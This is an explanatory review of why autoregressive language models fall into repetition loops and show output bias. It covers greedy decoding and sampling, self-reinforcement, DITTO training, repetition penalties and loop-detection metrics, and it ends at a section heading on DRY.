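# Repetition and output bias in autoregressive language models: the candidate explanations and the evidence for each

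## What repetition and output bias are, and how they are measured

An autoregressive language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word, or a symbol such as a newline) at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and the chat models of 2026 all work this way. These models tend to repeat themselves, at worst writing one phrase over and over until they reach a length limit. Even when they are not looping, they favour some tokens more than their training text justifies. This is called output bias, a systematic difference between how often a model predicts or writes a token and how often that token appears in the reference text.

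Researchers have proposed several causes, including the rule that picks the next token, feedback from text already repeated, parts of the network that copy, repetition in the training text, the training objective, and uncertainty about what should come next. These explanations are hard to compare, partly because researchers often use "repetition" to refer to different measurements.

### How a model produces text

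At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $u_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. $t$ is the temperature, and $t=1$ leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Suppose the text is "the dog" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "ran", "barked" and "slept", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At $t=1$, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "ran" to 0.87, while a temperature of 2 flattens it and lowers the probability of "ran" to 0.51.

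A decoding rule then picks a token, which is added to the end of the text, and the calculation runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, but this does not guarantee the most probable sentence. In the example in Hugging Face's *How to generate text*, greedy decoding picks words with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, producing "The nice woman" with probability 0.2. Starting with a word of probability 0.4 would be better if a word of probability 0.9 followed, since the product is 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts at each step, choosing those with the highest products.

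The alternative is to draw the token at random from the distribution, usually after excluding unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "ran" and "barked" in the toy example, rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27, and excludes "slept".

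The probabilities themselves come from maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

over the training text. Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. During this training the preceding tokens are always real text. The model never has to continue its own output, which is exactly what it does afterwards.

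The network that computes the logits is, in almost all the work on this subject, a transformer. It keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and each layer adds to that vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a 2024 survey, writes the update for layer $l$ as

$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l$$

The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. The term $a^l$ comes from attention heads, which read the vectors at earlier positions and add a weighted mixture of them to the current one. Earlier text can affect a prediction only through attention, so any copying must involve attention. The term $f^l$ comes from a feed-forward layer, which works on the current position alone. Each of its thousands of neurons adds a fixed vector scaled by the neuron's activation.

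A transformer computes a word's logit, or score, by multiplying the final vector by that word's column in an output matrix. The final vector is a sum of contributions from components such as attention heads and neurons, so the logit is also a sum, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) explains. Researchers can therefore calculate how much a single head or neuron added to a repeated word's score, though only approximately, because transformers also rescale the vectors along the way.

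### What a loop looks like, and what is not a loop

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) includes examples of typical GPT-2 output. One prompt was the start of a sentence about a song with excerpts in several languages, "including French, Spanish,". Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 continued with German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, then repeated "Portuguese" to the end of the sample. Another prompt described the walking legs of a crustacean. GPT-2 wrote that the first pair was armed with a "long-range laser cannon", then repeated the sentence for the second and third pairs, changing only the number of the pair.

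The "Portuguese" example repeats a single token, or nearly does, given the commas. The laser cannon example repeats a sentence with one word changed each time. A transformer that Welleck and colleagues trained produced a clearer example of phrase repetition, writing "We're going to crash." until it reached its length limit.

Two other patterns can occur without a loop. A model may give too much next-token probability to words already in its context, even when a person wrote all of that context. It may also give too much probability to common tokens, whether or not they have appeared recently. These patterns are easy to confuse because almost any passage of a hundred English words contains "the", "of" and a comma, so a model that merely over-predicted "the" would look like one that over-predicts words from its context.

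Loop entry (how a loop starts) is distinct from loop persistence (why it continues), and an explanation of one may not explain the other. In a 2026 preprint, *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues asked the smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models to list the 88 constellations. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 through 88 were all Volans. The model may have started repeating because it had run out of constellations it could recall, but something else may have kept it repeating, such as the growing column of identical answers in its context. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) makes the same distinction for sentence loops, in which a sentence must recur before feedback from the repeated text can take over.

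### Counting repetition by hand

The commonest measure is the share of duplicate n-grams, an n-gram being any run of n consecutive tokens. Welleck and colleagues call it seq-rep-n:

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word is one token, the text "the dog ran and the dog ran and the dog ran home" has 12 tokens and so 9 four-grams. The first four are all different. The next four ("the dog ran and", "dog ran and the", "ran and the dog", "and the dog ran") repeat them, and the last, "the dog ran home", is new. Five of the 9 four-grams are therefore distinct, so seq-rep-4 is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44.

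The same text has 12 tokens, of which 5 are distinct and 7 repeat an earlier token, a share of 0.58. Welleck and colleagues apply this last count to a model's predictions. They run the model over real text, take its most probable next token at each position, and record how often that token occurs in the preceding window, which might be 128 words long. They call the result rep and compare it with how often the real next word occurs in the same window.

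Their baseline was a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. The model is now outdated, but the measurements are still central to the discussion. To measure sequence repetition, they gave the model 50 words of an article and had it write 100 more.

| Measure | Greedy model | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate four-grams in continuations (test set) | 0.442 | 0.006 |
| Next token found in the preceding 128 words | 62% | 49% |
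| Distinct tokens among next-token predictions (validation set) | 11,600 | 18,900 |

The medium-sized GPT-2 did no better on the first measure, scoring 0.506 against 0.005 for the human-written articles. So the average greedy continuation was about as repetitive as the sentence about the dog, while the articles had almost no duplicate four-grams. The greedy predictions also used roughly 40% fewer distinct tokens than the real text.

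The lower two rows of the table compare a model's top choice with the word a person actually wrote, and even a perfect model would show a gap there. If "the" were the most likely next word in a thousand places, with probability 0.3 in each, a perfect model's top choice would be "the" a thousand times, while the real text would have it about 300 times. Results in Welleck and colleagues' appendix suggest that much of the gap is of this kind. When they drew the prediction from the 50 most probable tokens instead of taking the top one, the share found in the window fell from 0.627 to 0.511 on the test set, compared with 0.487 for human text. With top-p sampling at 0.9 it was 0.462, slightly below the human figure. The top-choice count is therefore only an indirect measure of whether a model gives context words too much probability. A direct test would add up all the probability the model gives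 those words and compare the total with how often they really come next.

### What the measures miss

Repetition is often correct. The share of top-choice predictions that repeated a word from the window was 0.627, and the share that both repeated a word and missed the true next token was 0.352, so about 44% of the repeats were right. The n-gram count can also be high for ordinary verse. The first verse of "London Bridge is falling down" (17 words, 14 four-grams, 11 of them distinct) scores 0.21, about 35 times the average for human Wikipedia text. The count can also miss repetition, because a word written four times in a row makes only one four-gram and so adds no duplicates. The same score can result from one loop that began early or from several short loops that the model left again.

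Code also depends on repetition, so penalizing all repetition can degrade it. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already used, to another Gemma 4 model. At a penalty strength of 1.30, 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust programming task ran to the length limit with steadily worse syntax. After using the correct command `writeln!`, the model drifted to `writable!`, which does not exist.

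Loop detectors try to avoid this by requiring far more repetition than ordinary text contains. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some span of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. If the repeating unit is $m$ tokens long, the loop must run for at least $30 + 19m$ tokens, which is 49 for a single repeated token and 410 for a 20-token sentence. This threshold suits the very long outputs of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but it would be nearly useless on the 200-token passages that Holtzman and colleagues studied. Their rule requires only that a phrase of two or more tokens occur at least three times in a row at the end of the text, and it flagged 0.28% of human passages. Neither rule flags the dog sentence, since it breaks out of its loop with "home".

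Exact matching also misses loops in which a number changes with each repetition. In the laser-cannon text, every stretch of 30 tokens contains an ordinal such as "second" or "third", so no stretch of that length recurs. The changing numbers in the list of constellations have the same effect. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore added a rule for "soft loops", which are at least four consecutive lines that are identical once the list markers are removed. They checked their combined detector against human judgement on 81 outputs. About 12% of the outputs it flagged were not loops, and it missed about 18% of the real ones. Loop rates from automatic detectors have errors of about that size, so a difference of a few percentage points between two studies with different rules means very little.

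### Loops in 2026

Models other than GPT-2 also repeat themselves. *ExpConCAD* (2026), a preprint on generating engineering designs from text, reports that the open model Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5% of samples with one version of the system and 10% with another. GPT-5 never did this in the same system. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found loops of digits in every kind of model it tested, but loops of whole statements mostly in reasoning models.

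The broadest recent count comes from optical character recognition (OCR), where a model reads a scanned page and writes out its text token by token. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* tests models on 2,165 pages from six old natural-history volumes, which experts transcribed by hand. *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* (van Strien, 2026) reports that 19 of the 26 models on the November 2026 edition got stuck in a loop on at least one page, and the worst got stuck on more than 6% of pages. On a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, one model wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." 1,490 times. Three others wrote the same sentence once on a blank page and stopped, which is another example of loop entry without persistence.

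Loops are convenient to count in OCR because the correct text is on the page. Van Strien detects them by compressing the last 500 characters of each output with a standard compression program, since repetitive text shrinks more. In notes he labels a work in progress, this method caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones, though he had chosen the thresholds on the same data. The false alarms were typically tables and the rows of dots in an index, while the misses included loops in which a number increased with each repetition. Reaching the length limit doesn't prove that an output looped either, since more than half of the 190 pages that hit the limit in a set of historical newspapers were simply long.

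## Why choosing the most likely token leads to repetition

The oldest explanation of loops is that the decoding rule causes them. People often write words that were not the most predictable choice, so a rule that always picks the most probable token will produce text unlike theirs, even if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the decoding rule is the only cause, sampling from the model's probabilities should stop the loops without any change to the model, and for GPT-2 it stops nearly all of them.

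### GPT-2 under different decoding rules

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, the opening paragraphs of web documents it had not seen in training, each at most 40 tokens long. The model continued each text until it produced an end-of-document token or reached 200 tokens. They recorded how many of the 5,000 generated passages ended in a loop, which they defined as three repeats in a row.

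They also measured perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Its inverse, shown in the last column of the table, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the $N$ tokens of the text.

| Decoding rule | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity | Average probability per token |
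|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.29 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.15 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.10 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.08 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.04 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | 0.08 |

Greedy decoding ended in a loop almost three quarters of the time. Pure sampling, which draws from the whole distribution at temperature 1, looped no more often than people did, but its passages were often incoherent. For example, a passage about stranded whales included a "white-bat and umidauda migration" across Australia. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tens of thousands of tokens to which GPT-2 gives a very small probability each, which together are drawn often enough to make a text incoherent. Top-p sampling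 is meant to remove these tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur at that point in the text.

Beam search had a lower loop rate partly because wider beams produced shorter texts, which had less room to loop. When the beam held 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

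GPT-2 assigned far less probability to the human text than to the loops that beam search produced. At the loops' perplexity of 1.48, a 200-token passage has a probability of about $10^{-34}$, compared with about $10^{-219}$ at the human text's perplexity of 12.38. A better search for probable text would therefore not favor what the person wrote. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the gap arises because people avoid stating the obvious, so natural text rarely stays highly predictable for long.

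### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

Some of that gap would exist without any such habit. If a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is only $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$, so it will almost certainly never occur. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely, with probability $0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40}$, or about $5.9 \times 10^{-30}$. But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads, and their combined probability is 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97% of the probability.

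A perfect model of this coin gives heads a probability of 0.6 at every toss. Greedy decoding would write "heads" 100 times, producing a loop even though the model has no fault. The most likely outcome can also be atypical for continuous quantities. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) explains that draws from a standard normal distribution with a large number $d$ of dimensions nearly all lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre.

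The coin's tosses are independent, so the best choice is the same every time, but the most probable next token in a text depends on what came before. After "the", for example, it is hardly ever "the" again. Greedy decoding loops only if the most probable tokens lead back to a phrase the text has already used.

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, point out that a model that ignored context would repeat one token forever under greedy decoding. Suppose a model always gives each token its overall frequency, say 0.05 for "the" and 0.04 for the end-of-text token, with everything else rarer. Greedy decoding picks "the" at every step and never stops, even though the most probable complete output is empty. The empty output has probability 0.04, while "the" followed by the end-of-text token has only 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002.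 Riley and Chiang's neural models failed in similar ways when they had little information to work from. Beam search produced short outputs, and greedy decoding produced long, repetitive ones. Riley and Chiang suggested that the models might not be sensitive enough to context, which would make the loops partly a fault of the model.

### How a little bad data can spoil the most probable output

Even a model that used context perfectly could have a useless output as its mode, the single most probable output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show this with a short calculation in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples have one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good translation a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/20$ and each bad output a probability of $\varepsilon/10$. A bad output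 becomes the mode only if $\varepsilon$ is more than 1/3.

Now suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and $2^{100}$ different abstracts would be equally good. The threshold falls to about $10/2^{100}$, or $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode is a bad output, even though random sampling would produce a bad output only once in a trillion attempts.

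The bad outputs win because there are so few of them, while the good ones have to share their probability among an enormous number of alternatives. Errors with a lot of variety have the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelt. The mode has no errors, but only about 1 random sample in 38,000 would be free of them. (The paper puts this chance at $10^{-100}$, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelt.)

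They then searched for the exact modes of real models. This is feasible because adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The mode was empty for 57.7% of Chinese sentences in a translation model and for 28.7% of inputs in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. In LLaMA-7B, a general model from Meta, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions, and some of the other modes repeated the prompt. In two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions or chat, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%.

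The translation model's most likely output was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the probability of the empty output fell with length. This fits the calculation, since a long sentence has so many acceptable translations that the probability of each one falls even faster.

Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, in the translation and story models. Fixing the length excludes the empty output, so a repetitive loop should appear if it is the most probable text that remains. The results were almost always fluent when the length was sufficient. For a headline about an attack in Thailand, the most probable output of any length was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people."

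This is better evidence about empty outputs than about repetition. Twelve tokens are too few to show much looping, and the experiments did not vary the amount of bad text in the training data. A repeated phrase could well serve as the bad output, because there are far fewer ways to repeat a phrase than to write an article, but the searches did not test this.

### Repetition when many continuations are acceptable

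The calculation about abstracts suggests that the problem should grow as a task becomes more open-ended. Translation systems were known for outputs that were too short and story generators for repetition, but these systems also differ in size, training data and output length. Riley and Chiang held those factors fixed by training models on one task, translating transcribed TED talks from German or Chinese into English. They cut the source sentences to between 0% and 100% of their length, in steps of 10 percentage points, and left the English sentences whole. A model given the full source sentence did ordinary translation, while a model given 10% of it had only a few words to work from and had to make up the rest.

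When the model had the full source sentence, its translations contained about as much repetition as human translations. Repetition rose as the source became shorter. For example, one talk had a sentence about the life expectancy of a child born in New Delhi. The model with the full source translated it correctly using beam search. With 30% of the source, the output ended with "a new world" four times in a row, and with 10%, the output was only "a child" eight times in a row.

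Riley and Chiang also drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. The samples were as repetitive as the human translations at every source length, so the excess repetition was in the most probable outputs and not in the distribution as a whole.

They then tested whether a more spread-out distribution was enough to cause repetition. They used label smoothing, which trains a model towards a mixture of the correct next token and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This had almost no effect on repetition, and they concluded that spread alone could not be the cause. The test is weaker than it looks, because smoothing gives every token the same small extra share. An ideal model would still rank its tokens in the same order, so greedy decoding would produce the same text as before. Cutting the source sentence spreads the probabilities in a different way, by adding plausible continuations.

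Loops also occur in tasks that are not open-ended. Most of van Strien's OCR models looped, even though the scanned page largely determines the correct text.

### What the decoding rule leaves unexplained

If the decoding explanation is right, lowering the temperature should produce more loops, because it brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Suppose that at temperature 1 the token that continues a loop has probability 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds, from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, so the alternative's chance falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 82. In GPT-2, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the loop rate of top-k sampling from 0.78% to 8.86%.

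Newer models show the same effect. In the preprint *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked two open models for structured output, such as JSON records, tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 new tokens. Each model produced 360 outputs per setting, and the table shows how many looped until the limit.

| Sampling settings | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommendation | 59 | 54 |
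| Temperature 0.6, all tokens allowed | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, all tokens allowed | 24 | 0 |

Both developers recommend a temperature of 0.6 with top-p sampling. Most of the improvement in the table comes from the higher temperature. Sampling from all tokens also helps a little, because top-p can exclude every token that would end a loop.

But Qwen3-4B still looped until it reached the output limit in 24 of 360 outputs when decoding gave the most probable token no advantage beyond the model's own probabilities. Loop rates also varied with the type of prompt. Under the recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops of any length in 21% of Qwen's structured outputs and 0% of its prose, and in 16% of Llama's structured outputs and 7% of its prose. The decoding rule was the same for structured outputs and prose, so it cannot account for the difference.

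Raising the temperature further can make the text incoherent. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, a preprint covering 29 open models, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined one sampling step in a story generated by Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 1, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 kept 4 candidate tokens. At temperature 2, it kept 51,845, because the flatter distribution needed that many to reach 90% of the probability. Text generated this way was a jumble of words from the first paragraph.

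The same preprint also reports evidence that near-greedy decoding does not always loop. A rule called top-nσ keeps only tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest one. With that number set to 1, the rule left a single candidate at the median step in Roush and colleagues' 16,000-token tests, so it was equivalent to greedy decoding in at least half the steps. Yet on long writing tasks where models could end their output at any point, about 93% of its outputs were coherent and did not end in a loop. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough, since the prompts and the definition of a loop differ, and a few random choices may be enough to avoid many loops. Still, something besides the decoding rule has probably reduced looping since 2019.

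Looping has not declined equally across models. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models, but severe looping returned with reasoning models. Lazaridis and colleagues found loops in Gemma 4 under default sampling, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that verbatim loops are especially visible in long chats, small local models and models compressed to lower numerical precision. Output length matters even within one model. In a small test on school mathematics problems in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B became repetitive at low temperatures only when it wrote long reasoning before its answer.

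Welleck and colleagues objected early on that a better decoding rule does not repair the underlying model, a point that *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) repeats. For example, GPT-2 gave the tokens in its greedy text an average probability of about two thirds, even though most of the passages ended in loops that people almost never write. Holtzman and colleagues also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase is repeated, even if it consists of randomly chosen text. A decoding rule can select a phrase because of that rise, but the rise itself comes from the model, which computes the probabilities before the rule is applied.

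## Why a loop, once begun, is hard to leave

Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, repeat the sentence before, according to *Learning to Break the Loop*. A model trained on these articles therefore sees hardly any examples of immediate repetition. Yet once a sentence has occurred twice in a row, the model usually gives a third copy a higher probability than it gave the second. Researchers call this feedback self-reinforcement, and it is the main explanation for why loops last.

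### Measuring the feedback

Xu and colleagues measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikitext-103. They took a sentence, pasted 100 more copies after it, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

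One earlier copy of a sequence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The probabilities kept rising with almost every further copy until they levelled off. This happened even with random strings, as in Holtzman and colleagues' earlier tests, so the effect looks like a general tendency to copy.

The probability of a repeated sentence rose faster and levelled off higher if the sentence was more probable at the start. This may partly explain why greedy decoding loops so often, since it writes sentences made of highly probable tokens. Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling helps both by producing less probable sentences and by sometimes drawing a token that breaks the repetition. They did not test these two effects separately.

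Pasting in copies made it possible to study any sentence, but a model's own loops could behave differently. In one model-written loop, about a crater "located on the southern edge of the northern highlands", the probability of "located" rose in the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, later found rising probabilities both in loops that a model produced on its own and in loops that a prompt set up. The probabilities in the two differed even when the output was identical, especially in the early cycles.

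The effect persists in newer models. Chen and Wang repeated spans of text up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the odds in favour of the repeated token at a typical position were roughly 400 to 1 in Llama-3.2-3B and tens of millions to 1 in Gemma-2-9B.

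Some evidence also comes from speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), a preprint about models that listen and talk at the same time, describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not occurred. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

Repetition does not make a word more probable everywhere, though. The single-author preprint *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability directly after the repeats and in a new sentence after them. Directly after the repeats, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies. In the new sentence, it usually rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probability in the new sentence averaged 0.22 after 3 copies and 0.07 after 30.

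Wang reports a decline in all 13 models tested, but the main measure compares the value at 30 copies with the highest value at any count, including 30, so it cannot show a rise. The average curves are better evidence, since they peaked before 30 copies in 10 of the 11 autoregressive models. Repetition reliably strengthens the continuation of the repeated pattern, so a model that starts a different sentence may have a fair chance of leaving the loop.

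### Training the feedback away

If self-reinforcement keeps loops going, removing it should shorten them. Xu and colleagues tried this with a training method they named DITTO. They built artificial training texts by repeating a sentence until it filled the model's 1,536-token input, then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of these and ordinary text. On the repeated text, they minimised

$$-\log\left(1-\left|\,p_n-\lambda\, p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

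where $p_n$ is the probability of a token in copy $n$ and $p_{n-1}$ is its probability in the copy before. The loss is lowest when $p_n = \lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value they used for Wikipedia text, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after that.

After training, the probabilities fell quickly on pasted copies, as intended. The table shows the results when the model continued Wikipedia articles for 100 tokens under greedy decoding.

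| | Ordinary training | DITTO | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate four-grams | 44.2% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| Duplicate sentences | 14.5% | 2.9% | 0.01% |
| Perplexity on real text | 25.7 | 24.3 | |

Duplicate sentences fell by four fifths, and the model became slightly better at predicting real text. Human raters preferred the DITTO model's greedy output to the original model's in 84% of comparisons. With top-p sampling at 0.9, only 1.4% of the original model's four-grams were duplicates, but raters still preferred DITTO 65% of the time.

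This supports the idea that feedback sustains sentence loops. The test is imperfect, because DITTO directly trains the model against the kind of text that the duplicate-sentence measure counts. DITTO also left half of the duplicate four-grams, so something else must sustain shorter repetitions. The training also did not generalize to longer texts. When Xu and colleagues trained with artificial texts of only 150 tokens, the probabilities stayed low at first but climbed again in longer runs of copies.

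### The arithmetic of escape

High probabilities alone don't say how long a loop will last. Chen and Wang give a way to calculate this. Suppose the repeating unit has $L$ tokens, and let $q_l$ be the probability of the token that continues the loop at position $l$. As long as the loop continues, the text is known in advance, so a single run of the model over pasted copies gives every $q$. The probability of completing one more copy is

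$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_L$$

and the probability of completing at least $m$ more is the product of the $Q$ values for those $m$ copies.

If $q$ is 0.99 at every position and the unit has 10 tokens, $Q$ is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. A model that samples from all tokens has nearly a 10% chance of leaving the loop during each copy, and it completes $Q/(1-Q)$, or about 9.5, further copies on average. If $q$ rises to 0.9999, the average rises to about 1,000 copies. The loop has a 74% chance of continuing for another 3,000 tokens, although the model could leave it at any step.

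Top-p sampling can make it impossible to leave a loop by sampling a different token. With p = 0.9, a token with probability 0.99 reaches the required total alone, so top-p discards all the others and that token's probability becomes 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. For any p above 0.5, a position locks exactly when $q$, the probability of the token that continues the loop, is at least p. If every position in the repeated unit stays locked, the loop can't end before the output limit.

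A low temperature makes locking easier if it is applied before top-p. Hugging Face's software uses this order, so with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p at 0.9, a $q$ of 0.823 is enough. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, applies top-p first by default, so the threshold for $q$ stays at 0.9.

A model can leave a loop at any open position, so its chance of escape depends most on the weakest token in the repeated unit. Chen and Wang found that the typical position was above the 0.9 threshold from the first repetition, but it took 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, for half of the sentences to have every position above it. Models also differ greatly in how easily they leave a loop when sampling from all tokens. After 200 copies, the median chance of leaving during the next copy was about 1 in 10 for Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 6,000 for Qwen3-8B.

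### Penalties that stay fixed and penalties that grow

Most software offers several kinds of repetition penalty. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance, so the total penalty grows as the loop continues.

Log-odds make the effect easy to calculate. The log-odds of a probability $q$ are $\ln(q/(1-q))$, which is 4.6 for 0.99 and 2.2 for 0.9. If the penalty $d$ applies only to the loop token, it lowers that token's log-odds by exactly $d$. Under top-p at 0.9, the position stays locked as long as

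$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\geq\; 2.2$$

Penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise the locking threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945, respectively. A loop with $q = 0.99$ therefore stays locked under a penalty of 2 but not under a penalty of 3. If self-reinforcement then pushes $q$ above 0.9945, the loop locks again. A fixed penalty cannot guarantee an escape unless $q$ stops rising before it reaches the new threshold.

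A frequency penalty of 0.5 reaches 2.5 after five copies, which is enough to break the loop at $q = 0.99$. If $q$ keeps rising, it takes more copies for the penalty to become large enough. But many programs count only recent tokens, by default the last 64 in llama.cpp. A token that occurs once in a 30-token unit can appear at most three times in that window, so its penalty never exceeds 1.5 and in practice acts like a fixed penalty.

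The calculation leaves out the fact that alternatives to the loop token may also have appeared earlier and been penalized. Chen and Wang's guarantee therefore depends on tokens that are not yet in the text. The model is certain to leave the loop if the penalty eventually exceeds the loop token's unpenalized advantage over all of those unseen tokens combined.

To test this, they repeated 150 spans per model, including Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, lines of dialogue and code. The table shows the share of spans in which every position stayed locked throughout the last ten repetitions. Gemma-2-2B has its own column because it behaved very differently under the fixed penalties. The multiplicative penalty divides positive logits.

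| Sampling settings | Ten models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens allowed | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 88–100% | 71% |
| with presence penalty 1 | 77–100% | 19% |
| with frequency penalty 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% | 15% |
| with multiplicative penalty 1.1, last 64 tokens | 31–99% | 7% |
| with a stronger multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 0–35% | 0% |
| with frequency penalty, whole text | 0% | 0% |

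The pattern fits the theory well, but a frequency penalty over the whole text is not a good general remedy, because it also keeps growing for commas, common words and anything else the text needs repeatedly. When Chen and Wang applied a mild penalty to structured output from Llama-3.1-8B, the model produced 43% of the distinct items requested, compared with 66% without it.

### Why the multiplicative penalty is hard to set

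The most common repetition penalty in open-source software divides a repeated token's logit by a number such as 1.3 if the logit is positive, and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. In another single-author preprint, *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) points out that the penalty's strength therefore depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but can change which logits are positive.

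Suppose the loop token has a logit of 10 and its only rival, a new token, has a logit of 8. The loop token's probability is then 0.88. Dividing its logit by a penalty of 1.3 gives 7.7, which is below 8, and its probability falls to 0.42. If both logits were 9 lower, at 1 and −1, the loop token's probability would still start at 0.88, but the penalty would only reduce its logit to 0.77 and its probability to 0.85. The same penalty breaks one loop and barely affects the other, although the probabilities were identical before it was applied.

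Hollows tested this in five models by adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in another. Without a penalty, greedy decoding produced the same text in both runs. With a penalty of strength 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed. Two texts rarely agree again after they diverge, so most of these differences follow from an early one. The figures therefore don't mean that the penalty changed most individual choices.

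Strong penalties also damage text that needs repetition, as they did in the Gemma 4 programming task. On 200 real specifications for JSON records, a penalty of 1.3 cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of valid output from 97% to 23%. At 1.1 the share was still 95.5%, but Chen and Wang's results show that a penalty this mild leaves many loops unbroken.

### The gap in DRY

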